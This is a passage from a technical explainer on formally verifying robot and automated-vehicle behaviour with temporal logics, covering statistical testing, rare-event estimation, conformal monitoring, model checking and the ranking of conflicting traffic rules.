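The 3,000 clean runs add up to only 3 hours and 20 minutes of balancing, so they can't rule out a robot that falls in more than half of all hours. To support a limit of 0.1% per hour on the chance of a fall, the tester needs 3,000 clean hours, even if they are split into 2.7 million four-second runs.

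Short runs may also miss failures that develop gradually. Each test starts with the robot nearly upright and perhaps with a cool motor, while the last window of an hour starts in whatever state the previous window left the robot. But if falls cluster in a few bad hours, fewer than the estimated 59% of hours contain one. If the windows aren't independent, limiting the probability of a fall to 0.1% in each window guarantees only that the hourly probability is at most 900 × 0.1% = 90%.

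G(not fallen) requires the robot to stay upright for an unlimited number of windows. If the probability of a fall in each window is at least some fixed p above zero, regardless of what happened in earlier windows, the probability of surviving k windows is at most (1 − p)ᵏ. This approaches zero as k grows, so the robot eventually falls with probability 1. If the probability is exactly 0.1% per window, the average time to a fall is 1,000 windows, or about 67 minutes.

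*Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis* (Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues, 2023) notes that a failure probability of zero is impossible in its setting because Gaussian noise has no upper limit. A realistic requirement for a physical robot therefore includes a time limit and an acceptable probability of failure, such as "at most a 0.1% chance of a fall in an hour".

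### Estimating rare failures

Plain random sampling, often called Monte Carlo, needs many runs when failures are rare. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate takes about 100 failures. If one run in a million fails, that means about 100 million runs.

Scher and colleagues break the rare event into a series of more common ones. For the balancing robot, the method would first find a tilt that about half of all runs exceed. Among those runs, it would find a higher tilt that about half exceed, and so on up to 45 degrees. The product of these proportions estimates the probability of a fall. About 20 levels are enough for a one-in-a-million fall, because ½ multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly one in a million. The method measures progress by robustness, so it works for any STL rule with bounded windows.

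The difficult part is producing new random runs that have already reached a given level. The program takes the noise w₀ from one such run, draws fresh noise w₁, and considers the mixtures

w₀ cos θ + w₁ sin θ.

For independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, a mixture with any fixed angle θ has the same distribution as the original noise. The program picks an angle at random from those for which the run still reaches the level. If the simulator is a black box, the program has to run several simulations to find suitable angles. The method assumes that the noise distribution is known and that small changes in noise cause limited changes in robustness.

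Three simulated tests compared the method with plain sampling. In the first, a car in merging traffic had to reach a target score and, whenever its speed dropped below 18 metres per second, regain that speed within four steps. In the other two, a small plane had to land on a wire.

| Test | Failure probability, rare-event method | Failure probability, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Car with noisy distance sensor | 0.5% | 0.4 ± 0.05% |
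| Plane with varying start position | 0.85% | 0.60 ± 0.08% |
| Plane with noisy control surface | 0.026% | 0.13 ± 0.02% |

The last row is worrying because the rare-event estimate was about five times too low. At a rate of 0.026%, the 50,000 plain runs would have produced about 13 failures, but they produced about 65. This failure was common enough for plain sampling to expose the error. Scher and colleagues derive an error bound only for linear systems. It limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, but the dangerous error is an estimate that is too low.

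The method is still useful for finding out why a system fails. The failed landings in the last test shared a disturbance in one direction at 0.21 seconds, which gives an engineer something specific to investigate.

### Predicting whether the current run will pass

An operator may want to know during a run whether the robot is about to break a rule. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network to predict the rest of the run and calculates the robustness of the predicted trace. It then accounts for the network's errors with a statistical technique called conformal prediction.

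The allowance comes from calibration runs that played no part in training the network. For each one, the program subtracts the actual robustness from the predicted robustness, so a positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic. With K calibration runs and a permitted error rate δ, it sorts these differences from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

(K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

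For 199 runs and δ = 5%, let C be the 190th smallest prediction error. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being at most C. If C is 5 degrees, a predicted robustness of +7 gives a lower limit of +2, and the monitor predicts a pass. A prediction of +3 gives a lower limit of −2, so the monitor should issue a warning.

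This works however bad the network is, but a bad network makes C large and causes many unnecessary warnings. In an F-16 simulation, the rule required the plane to stay at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 5%, the error was at most C in 96 of 100 test runs. In a simulation of a car that had to stay in its lane, with only 200 calibration runs, the error was at most C in 95 of 100 test runs for each of two controllers.

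The guarantee is an average over all runs. At most 5% of them are predicted to pass and then break the rule. If only one run in ten is predicted to pass, up to half of those predicted to pass could still break the rule.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe a version that puts a separate limit on the prediction error at each future moment. These limits can show the operator which part of a rule is at risk, but this version has to divide δ among the moments. With 200 moments, each gets 0.025%, and the program needs at least 3,999 calibration runs before it can give any finite limit.

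### When use differs from the tests

The statistical limits hold in real use only if the test conditions match it. Suppose all 3,000 clean runs were on a dry floor, but 1% of real runs are on a wet one, where the robot falls half the time. The real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the reported limit. More clean runs on the dry floor would lower the reported limit without changing the real failure rate.

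Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* that real settings often violate this assumption. They weight each calibration run by how much more likely it is in use than in testing, which they estimate from a limited set of runs from actual use. Weighting can't help with the wet floor if no calibration run took place on one.

Another approach is to increase the error allowance. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how to make the allowance large enough for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the idea to errors in predicted robustness. Someone still has to justify the chosen distance, and a larger distance means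 more warnings.

### Putting the probability in the rule

Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL) includes the acceptable probability in the formula. For example,

P≤0.003 [F≤4 fallen]

means that the probability of a fall within four steps is at most 0.3%. The usual model is a Markov chain, which has a fixed probability for each move from one state to another.

Suppose that in each second, an upright robot starts to lean with probability 10%. A leaning robot falls with probability 1% and otherwise gets upright. Let uₙ and lₙ be the probabilities of a fall within n seconds from the upright and leaning states. They satisfy

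uₙ = 0.9uₙ₋₁ + 0.1lₙ₋₁,

lₙ = 0.01 + 0.99uₙ₋₁.

Starting from u₀ = l₀ = 0, these equations give u₄ = 0.28%, so an upright robot meets the requirement. This answer is exact for the model, but the model's probabilities must be estimated. If a leaning robot falls with probability 1.1% instead of 1%, u₄ rises to 0.31% and the robot no longer meets the requirement. Distinguishing 1% from 1.1% would take many thousands of observed leans.

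Some events, such as an operator's decisions, have no known probability. A Markov decision process can include them without assigning them probabilities, and a model checker can then compute the highest probability of failure over all possible decisions. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning* uses such models for a drone that works with a human operator to survey roads.

Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (PrSTL) attaches probabilities to predicates. A rule might require that, at every moment from 0 to 4 seconds, the tilt is at most 45 degrees with probability at least 99.9%. This limits the risk at each moment, which is weaker than limiting the risk for the whole run. With nine samples, the tilt could exceed 45 degrees at one or more of them in up to 0.9% of runs.

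### Proving an LTL rule by model checking

A model satisfies an LTL rule when none of its runs satisfies the rule's negation, so a model checker searches for a run that does. For example, it could check the response rule G(leaning → F upright) against a model of a robot with three states: upright, leaning freely, and stuck against a wall. The proposition "leaning" is true in the last two. An upright robot can stay upright or start to lean freely. A freely leaning robot either returns to upright or gets stuck, and a stuck robot stays stuck.

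1. **Negate the rule.** The result is F(leaning and G(not upright)), meaning that the robot leans at some step and is never upright again.
2. **Turn the negation into a Büchi automaton.** This is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite run. It accepts the run if it has a way of reading it that visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here it needs two states, "before" and "after". In "before", it can read any step and stay there, or move to "after" when the robot leans. In "after", which is the accepting state, it can continue only while the robot is not upright.
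3. **Combine the automaton with the model.** Each state of the combined system pairs a model state with an automaton state, so there are at most 3 × 2 = 6 pairs.
4. **Search for an accepted run.** In a finite system, one exists exactly when the search can reach a loop that contains an accepting state. Here the pair of "stuck" and "after" repeats forever, which gives the counterexample upright, leaning, then stuck forever.

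If the designer removes the wall, a leaning robot is always upright at the next step. The automaton can't stay in "after", so no accepted run exists, which completes the proof.

G(not fallen) is easier to check than the response rule. Its negation is F fallen, so any path to a fallen state is a counterexample, whatever happens next. The checker only has to determine whether the robot is fallen in any state the model can reach. For the response rule, reaching a leaning state isn't enough, because the robot may still recover, so the checker also has to look for loops.

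Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give an example of this difference in *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They checked a traffic light model with the model checker SPIN. F green held but GF green failed, so the light turned green at least once in every run, but in at least one run it eventually stopped turning green.

For a pedestrian crossing, SPIN took 275 seconds to prove that cars and pedestrians never had a green signal at the same time. It took about 2 seconds to refute the rule that pedestrians eventually get a signal once two are waiting. SPIN can stop searching when it finds a counterexample, but to prove a rule it has to cover every reachable state.

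The search time is proportional to the size of the combined system. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. In practice, the size of the model is often the greater obstacle. A model of the robot with 181 tilts and 201 rates has 36,381 states. Adding battery charge and motor temperature, with 100 values each, raises this to about 364 million.

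### Why no algorithm can settle every STL problem

STL models use real numbers, and one real number can store an unlimited amount of information. For example, a machine could store a whole number n as a signal with the value 1/2ⁿ. Halving the signal adds one to n, and doubling it subtracts one. A machine with two such signals and rules for switching between modes can run any computer program.

Let "fallen" mean that the program has stopped. An algorithm that could always decide G(not fallen) could then decide whether any program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so even a simple rule is undecidable for some continuous systems.

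Time windows can cause the same problem. The formula G(p → F[2,2] p) requires every occurrence of p to be followed by another exactly two seconds later. Since two seconds of continuous time can contain any number of events, such rules can copy an unlimited amount of information from one interval to the next. MITL therefore forbids windows such as [2,2].

Roop and colleagues make the problem decidable by sampling the signals at fixed intervals and rounding their values to three decimal places. They also bound the length of the run. Deadlines then become counts of steps, and SPIN can check the resulting rule like an LTL rule. In a 33-node model of a healthy heart, they required each activation of the upper chambers to be followed by an activation of the lower chambers 180 to 240 milliseconds later. SPIN took 66 seconds to prove that the model met this requirement.

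The proof is exact for the sampled and rounded signals. To extend it to continuous signals, Roop and colleagues assume that nothing changes between samples, and suggest that sampling at least at twice the signal's highest frequency is enough. That rate isn't enough for a rule with a threshold. A robot that rocks once a second, up to 50 degrees each way, can pass a 45-degree limit when sampled four times a second, because every reading can be about 35 degrees.

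A proof also can't correct a formula that doesn't express the intended rule. Another heart rule is meant to prevent dangerously fast beats. It requires the lower chambers' signal to be below a threshold at some moment between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds after each time they activate. A heart that beats every 200 milliseconds can satisfy this, because its signal drops between beats. To forbid early beats, the formula needs a G operator that requires the signal to stay below the threshold for a minimum time after each beat.

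### Bounded proofs for continuous systems

Other methods keep the continuous signals but limit the length of the run, the number of changes or the size of disturbances. POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* describes STLmc, which translates the model and the negated rule into one large logical formula. It then uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions, to search for a violation.

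STLmc also requires a safety margin ε. With ε = 2 degrees, it tries to prove that the robustness of the 45-degree rule is above 2 in every run, so the tilt must stay below 43. If it finds a run that peaks at 44 degrees, that run breaks the stricter requirement but not the original rule.

If STLmc finds no counterexample, the rule holds with that margin for all runs up to a time limit and a maximum number of changes, such as a predicate becoming true or false. In POSTECH's experiments, this maximum was 20 for models with linear motion but only 5 for those with general differential equations. A proof with a maximum of 5 might not cover a robot that crosses a threshold six times.

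For each short time interval, reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system could be in, given limits on the starting state and disturbances. If it shows that the robot's tilt at 1.5 seconds lies between 30 and 43 degrees, the predicate "tilt ≤ 45" is true for every possible run at that moment. If the range is 36 to 48 degrees, the result is undetermined, because some runs may exceed 45 degrees or the computed range may be wider than the true one.

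Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, trace an undetermined verdict back to the ranges that caused it and recompute only those, using shorter time intervals. They tested this on a simulated oscillator with a rule about avoiding one region and reaching another by a deadline. The rule had a three-second horizon, so in a ten-second simulation they could evaluate it at starting times from 0 to 7 seconds. Refinement reduced the undetermined part of that span from 4.5 seconds to 0.5. They proved the rule for the other 6.5 seconds.

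A bounded proof can cover different surroundings as well as different disturbances. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues verify a drone's fixed mission policy for all permitted arrangements of obstacles and no-fly zones. Their model includes the drone's step-by-step movement, its battery and its altitude limits. A mission fails if the drone enters an emergency state from which it can't safely recover.

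The solver treats the positions of obstacles and zones as unknowns. If it finds a solution, that solution describes a specific environment and a flight that fails in it. If no solution exists, the mission succeeds in every environment within the bounds. This is useful because there can be far too many environments to simulate one at a time. For example, five obstacles can be placed on a grid of 10 × 10 × 10 cells in about 8 trillion ways.

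The proof covers only the modelled drone, so a gust of wind or a faulty sensor that the model leaves out could still cause a real mission to fail. The real drone could also collide with something between two steps if the model checks only its position after each step.

### The gap between the model and the robot

Recorded runs can show that a model is wrong. Suppose a reachability analysis gives a range of 20 to 36 degrees at 1.5 seconds, but the balancing trace shows 38. If the sensor is accurate, either the equations are wrong or something outside the assumed limits happened, such as a harder push. The proof doesn't apply to that run, even though the robot stayed upright. A monitor can detect such mismatches by comparing each new trace with the predicted ranges.

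Statistics can also support a proof's assumptions. Suppose a proof shows that the robot never falls within four seconds if no push exceeds 5 newtons. If the model is otherwise accurate, the robot can fall only in runs with a harder push. If 3,000 random runs contain no harder push, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs do, and therefore that at most 0.1% end in a fall.

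Without the proof, 3,000 clean runs would have given the same limit. The proof is more valuable when the assumption has better support than testing the rule could provide, for example when a barrier physically prevents harder pushes.

### What a pass means for each method

| Method | Rules it can handle | What a pass means | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random test runs | Any rule that each run can settle | The failure rate per run is below a limit, with a stated confidence | Independent runs under the same conditions as use |
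| Rare-event estimation | STL rules with bounded windows | The estimated failure probability is acceptable | An accurate simulator and a known noise distribution |
| Conformal prediction | STL rules with bounded windows | The current run should keep the rule; at most a share δ of all runs get this prediction and then break it | Calibration runs from the same distribution as use |
| PCTL model checking | Limits on the probability of events | The model meets the limit | The model's states and probabilities |
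| LTL model checking | Any LTL rule | Every run of the model keeps the rule, however long | A finite-state model and its labelling |
| Bounded STL model checking | STL rules up to a time limit | Every run within the bounds keeps the rule by more than ε | The model and the limits on time and number of changes |
| Reachability analysis | STL rules with bounded windows | Every run from the permitted starting states keeps the rule | The equations of motion and the limits on disturbances |

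## Working with many rules that conflict: road traffic

The balancing robot had only a few rules, and its tester could write all of them. An automated car has to follow dozens, and lawmakers wrote most of them for human drivers and judges. Each rule needs its own formula, and sometimes the car can't obey all the rules at once.

### From a statute to a formula

Section 4(1) of Germany's road traffic regulation, the StVO, requires drivers, as a rule, to leave enough distance to stop behind the vehicle in front even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated this and eight other motorway rules into MTL. They collected the relevant passages from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, and restated each rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it. They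 then defined the predicates and combined them into a formula. In simplified form, the distance rule became

G((car ahead in the same lane and not O[0,3] cut-in starts) → gap > d).

O, "once", looks backwards. O[0,3] φ holds if φ was true at some moment in the last three seconds.

The statute gives no number for a safe gap. Maierhofer and colleagues chose a distance d that lets the rear car stop without a collision:

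d = v²/(2b) − v₁²/(2b₁) + v × r.

Here v and b are the rear car's speed and strongest braking, r is its reaction time, and v₁ and b₁ are the front car's speed and strongest braking. The first two terms are the stopping distances of the two cars. The researchers assumed that the front car can brake at 10.5 m/s² and the rear car at 10 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), d is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres. That reaction time is more realistic for a computer than for a person, and raising it to one second would increase d to 32 metres.

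When another car cuts into the gap, the driver behind is suddenly too close through no fault of their own. The formula therefore suspends the rule for three seconds, a period the researchers chose, from the start of the cut-in, which is when the other car first overlaps the lane while moving towards it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same rule but gives the car only two seconds (ten steps of 0.2 seconds) to restore the gap.

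The formula places no condition on the distance during those three seconds, so a driver could accelerate towards the car that cut in, brake at the last moment and still satisfy this rule. The formula also omits the words "as a rule", because G allows no exceptions other than the one for cut-ins.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It interprets tort law's duty of care rather than one country's traffic code. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), accidents that result from driving decisions would become rare if everyone on the road complied with RSS.

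*Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi et al., 2019) expresses the RSS rules for distances ahead and to the side in STL. RSS also compares stopping distances, but it assumes that the rear car may speed up before it reacts and may then brake only moderately. The table applies each paper's numbers to two cars travelling at 30 metres per second.

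| Assumption | Maierhofer and colleagues | Hekmatnejad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Rear car while reacting | constant speed | accelerates at up to 5.5 m/s² |
| Rear car's braking | 10 m/s² | at least 4 m/s² |
| Front car's braking | 10.5 m/s² | up to 10 m/s² |
| **Required gap** | **11 m** | **105 m** |

Most of the difference comes from the rear car's braking. These numbers also affect whether a three-second deadline is realistic. Suppose a car cuts in 5 metres ahead at the same speed. With the first set of numbers, if the rear car brakes at 1 m/s² for three seconds, the gap grows to 9.5 metres and the required gap falls to under 2 metres. With the second set, a driver who reacts after half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s² has a gap of 17.5 metres after three seconds but needs 30 metres.

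However, RSS doesn't forbid short gaps. A situation is dangerous only if the distances ahead and to the side are both too small, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, and RSS then requires a "proper response". For two cars in one lane, the STL formula has the form

G((safe and X not safe) → X response).

Hekmatnejad and colleagues use a version of STL with a next operator, X, because it evaluates samples. When the distance between two cars becomes unsafe, the rear car must limit its acceleration while reacting and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. Over the same period, the front car must not brake harder than 10 m/s². *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that such responses can reduce comfort and increase fuel consumption.

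The two approaches can give different results for the same driver. In one recording that Hekmatnejad and colleagues analysed, a car changed lanes about 20 metres ahead of another at 4.5 seconds. The rear driver should have been braking by 6.4 seconds, but the robustness of −7 implies that the rear car was accelerating at about 3 m/s². This broke the RSS rule, but the three-second exemption would have excused the driver until about 7.5 seconds.

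### What recorded traffic showed

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules on over 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. Only 62.9% kept the safe distance, although the assumed reaction time was shorter than most people can manage. More vehicles, 77.9%, obeyed the speed rule, and 94.9% avoided unnecessary braking. 36.6% kept all eight rules that the researchers could test together. The violation rates for the separate rules add up to 65%, and 63% of vehicles broke at least one rule, so few broke more than one.

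Some of the high scores mean little, because every vehicle satisfied the rules on stopping, reversing and forming an emergency lane only vacuously.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues monitored pairs of vehicles in 29 recorded motorway scenarios and found RSS violations in 5.9% of cases. Their main formula detects only a change from safe to dangerous, so it misses pairs that were already too close when the recording began. Including them raised the figure to 12.3%. These rates count improper responses by pairs of vehicles, so they aren't comparable with the 37% of vehicles that kept too short a distance.

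The result also depends heavily on the parameters. The researchers counted violations in one busy scenario under nine combinations of assumptions.

| Assumed acceleration and braking | 0.3 s response | 0.5 s response | 2 s response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler manoeuvres, stronger minimum braking | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| Usual values | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| More extreme manoeuvres, weaker minimum braking | 261 | 583 | 902 |

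The drivers did the same thing in all nine cases. Hekmatnejad and colleagues conclude that regulators have a role in setting the parameters. One set is unlikely to work for all conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that a distance that is safe on an icy hill would make a car too cautious for anyone to want on dry, flat pavement. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness. A regulator who chooses them therefore also decides how much delay the public should accept for a given reduction in risk.

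### Why joining the rules with "and" fails

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road too close to a car for it to stop in time, and a solid line separates the car's lane from the oncoming one. Three rules apply: never hit a pedestrian, stay at least 1 metre from pedestrians, and don't cross the line. The car has four options, shown here with invented distances.

| Option | Closest distance to pedestrian | Furthest over the line | Rules broken |
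|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 m (collision) | 0 m | collision, distance |
| Narrow swerve | 0.4 m | 0.5 m | distance, line |
| Wide swerve | 1.1 m | 1.2 m | line |
| Full lane change | 2.9 m | 3.0 m | line |

Every option breaks the conjunction of the three rules, so the verdict is the same for hitting the pedestrian as for avoiding them. Robustness is worse, because it ranks the collision above the wide swerve. It is the smallest of the margins, which is −1 for the collision and −1.2 for the swerve.

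The problem also appears in tests with many rules. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested two driving programs, a simple rule-based one and one trained by reinforcement learning, on *ScenicRules*, their benchmark of 19 driving rules and simulated traffic scenarios. They used 200 common scenarios and 27 based on collision reports, with 30 runs per scenario. Depending on the program and the type of scenario, between 76.6% and 99.3% of runs broke at least one rule. A search program chose the conditions to provoke violations, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary driving. When nearly every run breaks a rule, a pass-or-fail result gives little information about which program drives better.

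### Writing exceptions into the formula

The most direct remedy is to state when the car may cross the line:

G(over the line → pedestrian in the way).

All three swerves now keep the line rule, and the wide swerve keeps all three rules. However, the full lane change passes too, even with a lorry approaching. The rule's author could add that the oncoming lane must be clear and that the car must return within three seconds:

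G(over the line → (pedestrian in the way and oncoming lane clear and F[0,3] back in lane)).

This keeps the advantages of an ordinary specification. A run either passes or fails, and anyone can read in advance when the car may cross. It works well for a few predictable cases, such as the cut-in exemption.

It also assumes that the author foresaw the situation. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved around a scooter rider who had fallen out of a bike lane. If the labelling function counts only people on foot as pedestrians, the exception wouldn't cover the rider. A set of 12 rules has 66 pairs that might conflict, not counting combinations of three or more. Halder and colleagues call listing every combination cumbersome and often intractable.

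### Weighting the violations

Another remedy is to add up the violations and choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose the car gets one point for each metre by which it is too close to the pedestrian and one for each metre over the line. Braking in lane scores 1.0, the narrow swerve 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the wide swerve 1.2, so the car brakes in lane and hits the pedestrian.

Doubling the weight on the pedestrian's distance changes the scores to 2.0, 1.7 and 1.2, so the wide swerve wins. But if the pedestrian were further out and the car had to cross the line by 2.5 metres to leave enough room, braking in lane would win again, with a score of 2.0 against 2.5. A separate penalty for collisions would help, but it would need a weight too.

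Weighting the rules lets a large enough reduction in one violation offset an increase in another. This is reasonable for comfort and punctuality, where a passenger might accept slightly harder braking to arrive a minute earlier. It is much harder to justify for collisions and road markings. The engineer who sets those weights is deciding how much crossing of road markings is as bad as a collision, often without saying so. Halder and colleagues also note that suitable weights vary greatly from one scenario to another.

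### Ranking the rules

Ranking the rules avoids having to decide how much of one violation offsets another. The car first compares its options on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. This is called lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter. If collision ranks first, distance second and the line third, the collision rule eliminates braking in lane and the distance rule eliminates the narrow swerve. The wide swerve and the full lane change tie on both rules, so the car chooses the wide swerve, which crosses the line by less.

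A strict ranking can let a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweigh a large violation of a lower one. If two swerves pass the pedestrian at 0.700 and 0.701 metres, the second ranks higher even if it goes 2 metres further into the oncoming lane. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into levels, so that tiny differences count as ties. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and avoiding a collision ranks first, then making progress, then staying in lane.

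| What the car does | Collision level | Progress level | Lane level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest and doesn't return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane without colliding | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. This again uses weights, but they preserve the priority order because the number of levels is limited. The lane level never exceeds 3, so it can't outweigh one level of progress, which adds 4. Progress and lane together add at most 27, which is less than the 32 added by one collision.

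Halder and colleagues planned with 12 ranked STL rules in 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. Finding a plan with the single score took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a plan in 51.3% of scenarios. When both methods found a plan, the plans were almost equally good. Even on a powerful workstation, though, 0.38 seconds is nearly twice the 0.2 seconds between the planner's steps. The planner also assumed that other road users would keep a constant velocity.

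A rulebook is a more flexible ranking that can give two rules equal rank or leave their order open. Chang and colleagues score a run by adding up the weights of the rules it breaks. Each rule's weight is 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. In the pedestrian example, the weights are 4, 2 and 1. Braking in lane scores 6, the narrow swerve scores 3, and the wide swerve and the full lane change each score 1. The last two tie because the score depends on which rules are broken, not on how badly.

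This score can show differences between programs that the plain verdict doesn't. In the near-accident scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, the rule-based program broke some rule in 99.3% of runs and the trained one in 96.5%. On a scale where 1 means breaking every rule, the rule-based program averaged 0.470 and the trained one 0.252, so the rule-based program's violations were considerably more serious.

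### Relaxing the thresholds

A planner that treats every rule as a strict constraint may find no permitted action and simply stop. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, connect this behaviour with reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. Their remedy divides the rules into those that the car must keep and those that it may relax. In the pedestrian example, the relaxed rules would be

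G(distance ≥ 1 − δ₁) and G(metres over the line ≤ δ₂).

The planner searches for the smallest total δ₁ + δ₂ that makes some action possible. If "never hit a pedestrian" is non-negotiable, it chooses the narrow swerve, with a total of 1.1, and the car passes the pedestrian at 40 centimetres. If that rule is negotiable or missing, it chooses braking in lane, with a total of 1.0.

Because the smallest relaxation may not be the safest, Wu and Lyu add a second stage. It allows somewhat more relaxation and compares the remaining actions by the risk to each person or vehicle, calculated as collision probability × severity × vulnerability. The planner discards an action if another poses no more risk to any person or vehicle and less risk to at least one. With an extra 0.1 metres of relaxation, the wide swerve would become available.

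The paper tests this in two simulated scenarios. In one, an out-of-control car approached from behind while the automated car waited at a red light. The smallest relaxation moved the automated car only slightly into the emergency lane. The second stage made it accelerate and move further into that lane, which reduced the risk of a rear collision. The paper gives no success rates over larger sets of scenarios, so these tests illustrate how the method works without showing how often it helps.

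The choice of non-negotiable rules needs care. In both scenarios, the only non-negotiable rule was to stay on the drivable surface, so keeping a safe distance from pedestrians or cyclists was negotiable. The vulnerability formula also contains value judgements. With the paper's numbers, it gives a pedestrian a score of 0.91 and a car 0.40.

### Who decides the order

The 19 rules in ScenicRules have more than 10³⁵ possible rankings. Chang and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting the rules into seven groups and ranking the groups. Safety-critical rules come first, then compliance with road markings and boundaries, and finally progress and passenger comfort. Other situations may need a different order; an ambulance on duty, for example, might put progress above staying on the correct side of the road.

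They tested their ranking on a public dataset in which people had compared possible manoeuvres in 92 scenarios. The ranking agreed with the majority preference in 80.9% of comparisons. A random forest, a machine-learning method trained on such preferences, reached 82.3%. Individual people agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so 80.9% is a good result for a ranking not fitted to the data. Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to 86.0%, but those orders were chosen using the same preferences, so this figure may overstate how well they would work elsewhere.

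In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. Swerving to keep more distance ranked higher, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Unlike RSS, the 19 rules don't account for who is responsible.

The preferred manoeuvre depends on how the rules are defined as well as how they are ordered. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to stay on the correct side of the road, the preferred manoeuvre changed in 69 comparisons and the deciding rule changed in 171. For a car 1.8 metres wide, the narrow swerve around the pedestrian would break the original rule but satisfy the new one.

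A ranking that matches majority preference could still be unlawful or unfair to a minority of road users. Engineers can calculate the consequences of each ranking, but lawmakers or regulators are better placed to choose between rankings that shift risk from one group to another. Halder and colleagues also propose that, while the car is driving, a safety operator or an automated system should approve any intentional violation, and that without approval the car should perform a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

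### Can formulas capture the law?

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so its maker can apply an exact rule. Exact rules also make audits easier, because two people who check the same recording against the same formula get the same verdict, and a manufacturer can't redefine "safe distance" after an accident.

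The software needs some threshold in any case, and a published formula lets outsiders examine it. The threshold is harder to examine if a language model interprets the rules. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a language model to choose manoeuvres, then checks its choices against formulas, including a version of the German distance rule. It doesn't rely on traffic rules in the prompt, because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

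One objection to formalising traffic law is that legal terms have what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but someone has to judge whether it covers roller skates. Traffic law deliberately uses such terms. Section 1(2) of the StVO, for example, forbids obstructing others more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. Maierhofer and colleagues cite it for their rule on traffic flow, which requires a car with no slow vehicle ahead to travel less than 15 metres per second below the highest speed available to it. A driver taking a damaged car to the next exit at 16 metres per second below that speed violates the formula, although a court might well find the obstruction unavoidable.

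Courts can also excuse a violation afterward. Many legal systems would treat the swerve around the pedestrian as necessity, where a judge weighs the harm avoided against the harm caused. A fixed ranking settles that trade-off in advance for every car that runs the software. This is more predictable, but a mistake in the ranking would recur in every similar situation until someone corrected it.

Formulas are easier to justify for rules about speed and distance, where the software needs a number anyway and the law already refers to a physical quantity. They are harder to justify as a replacement for words such as "unavoidable". Coverage is also incomplete. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) noted that existing STL work covered basics such as speed limits and safe distances, but not more elaborate rules such as those for overtaking or zipper merging. A manufacturer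 can use a formula to show that its car followed one documented reading of the law, but a court can reject that reading.
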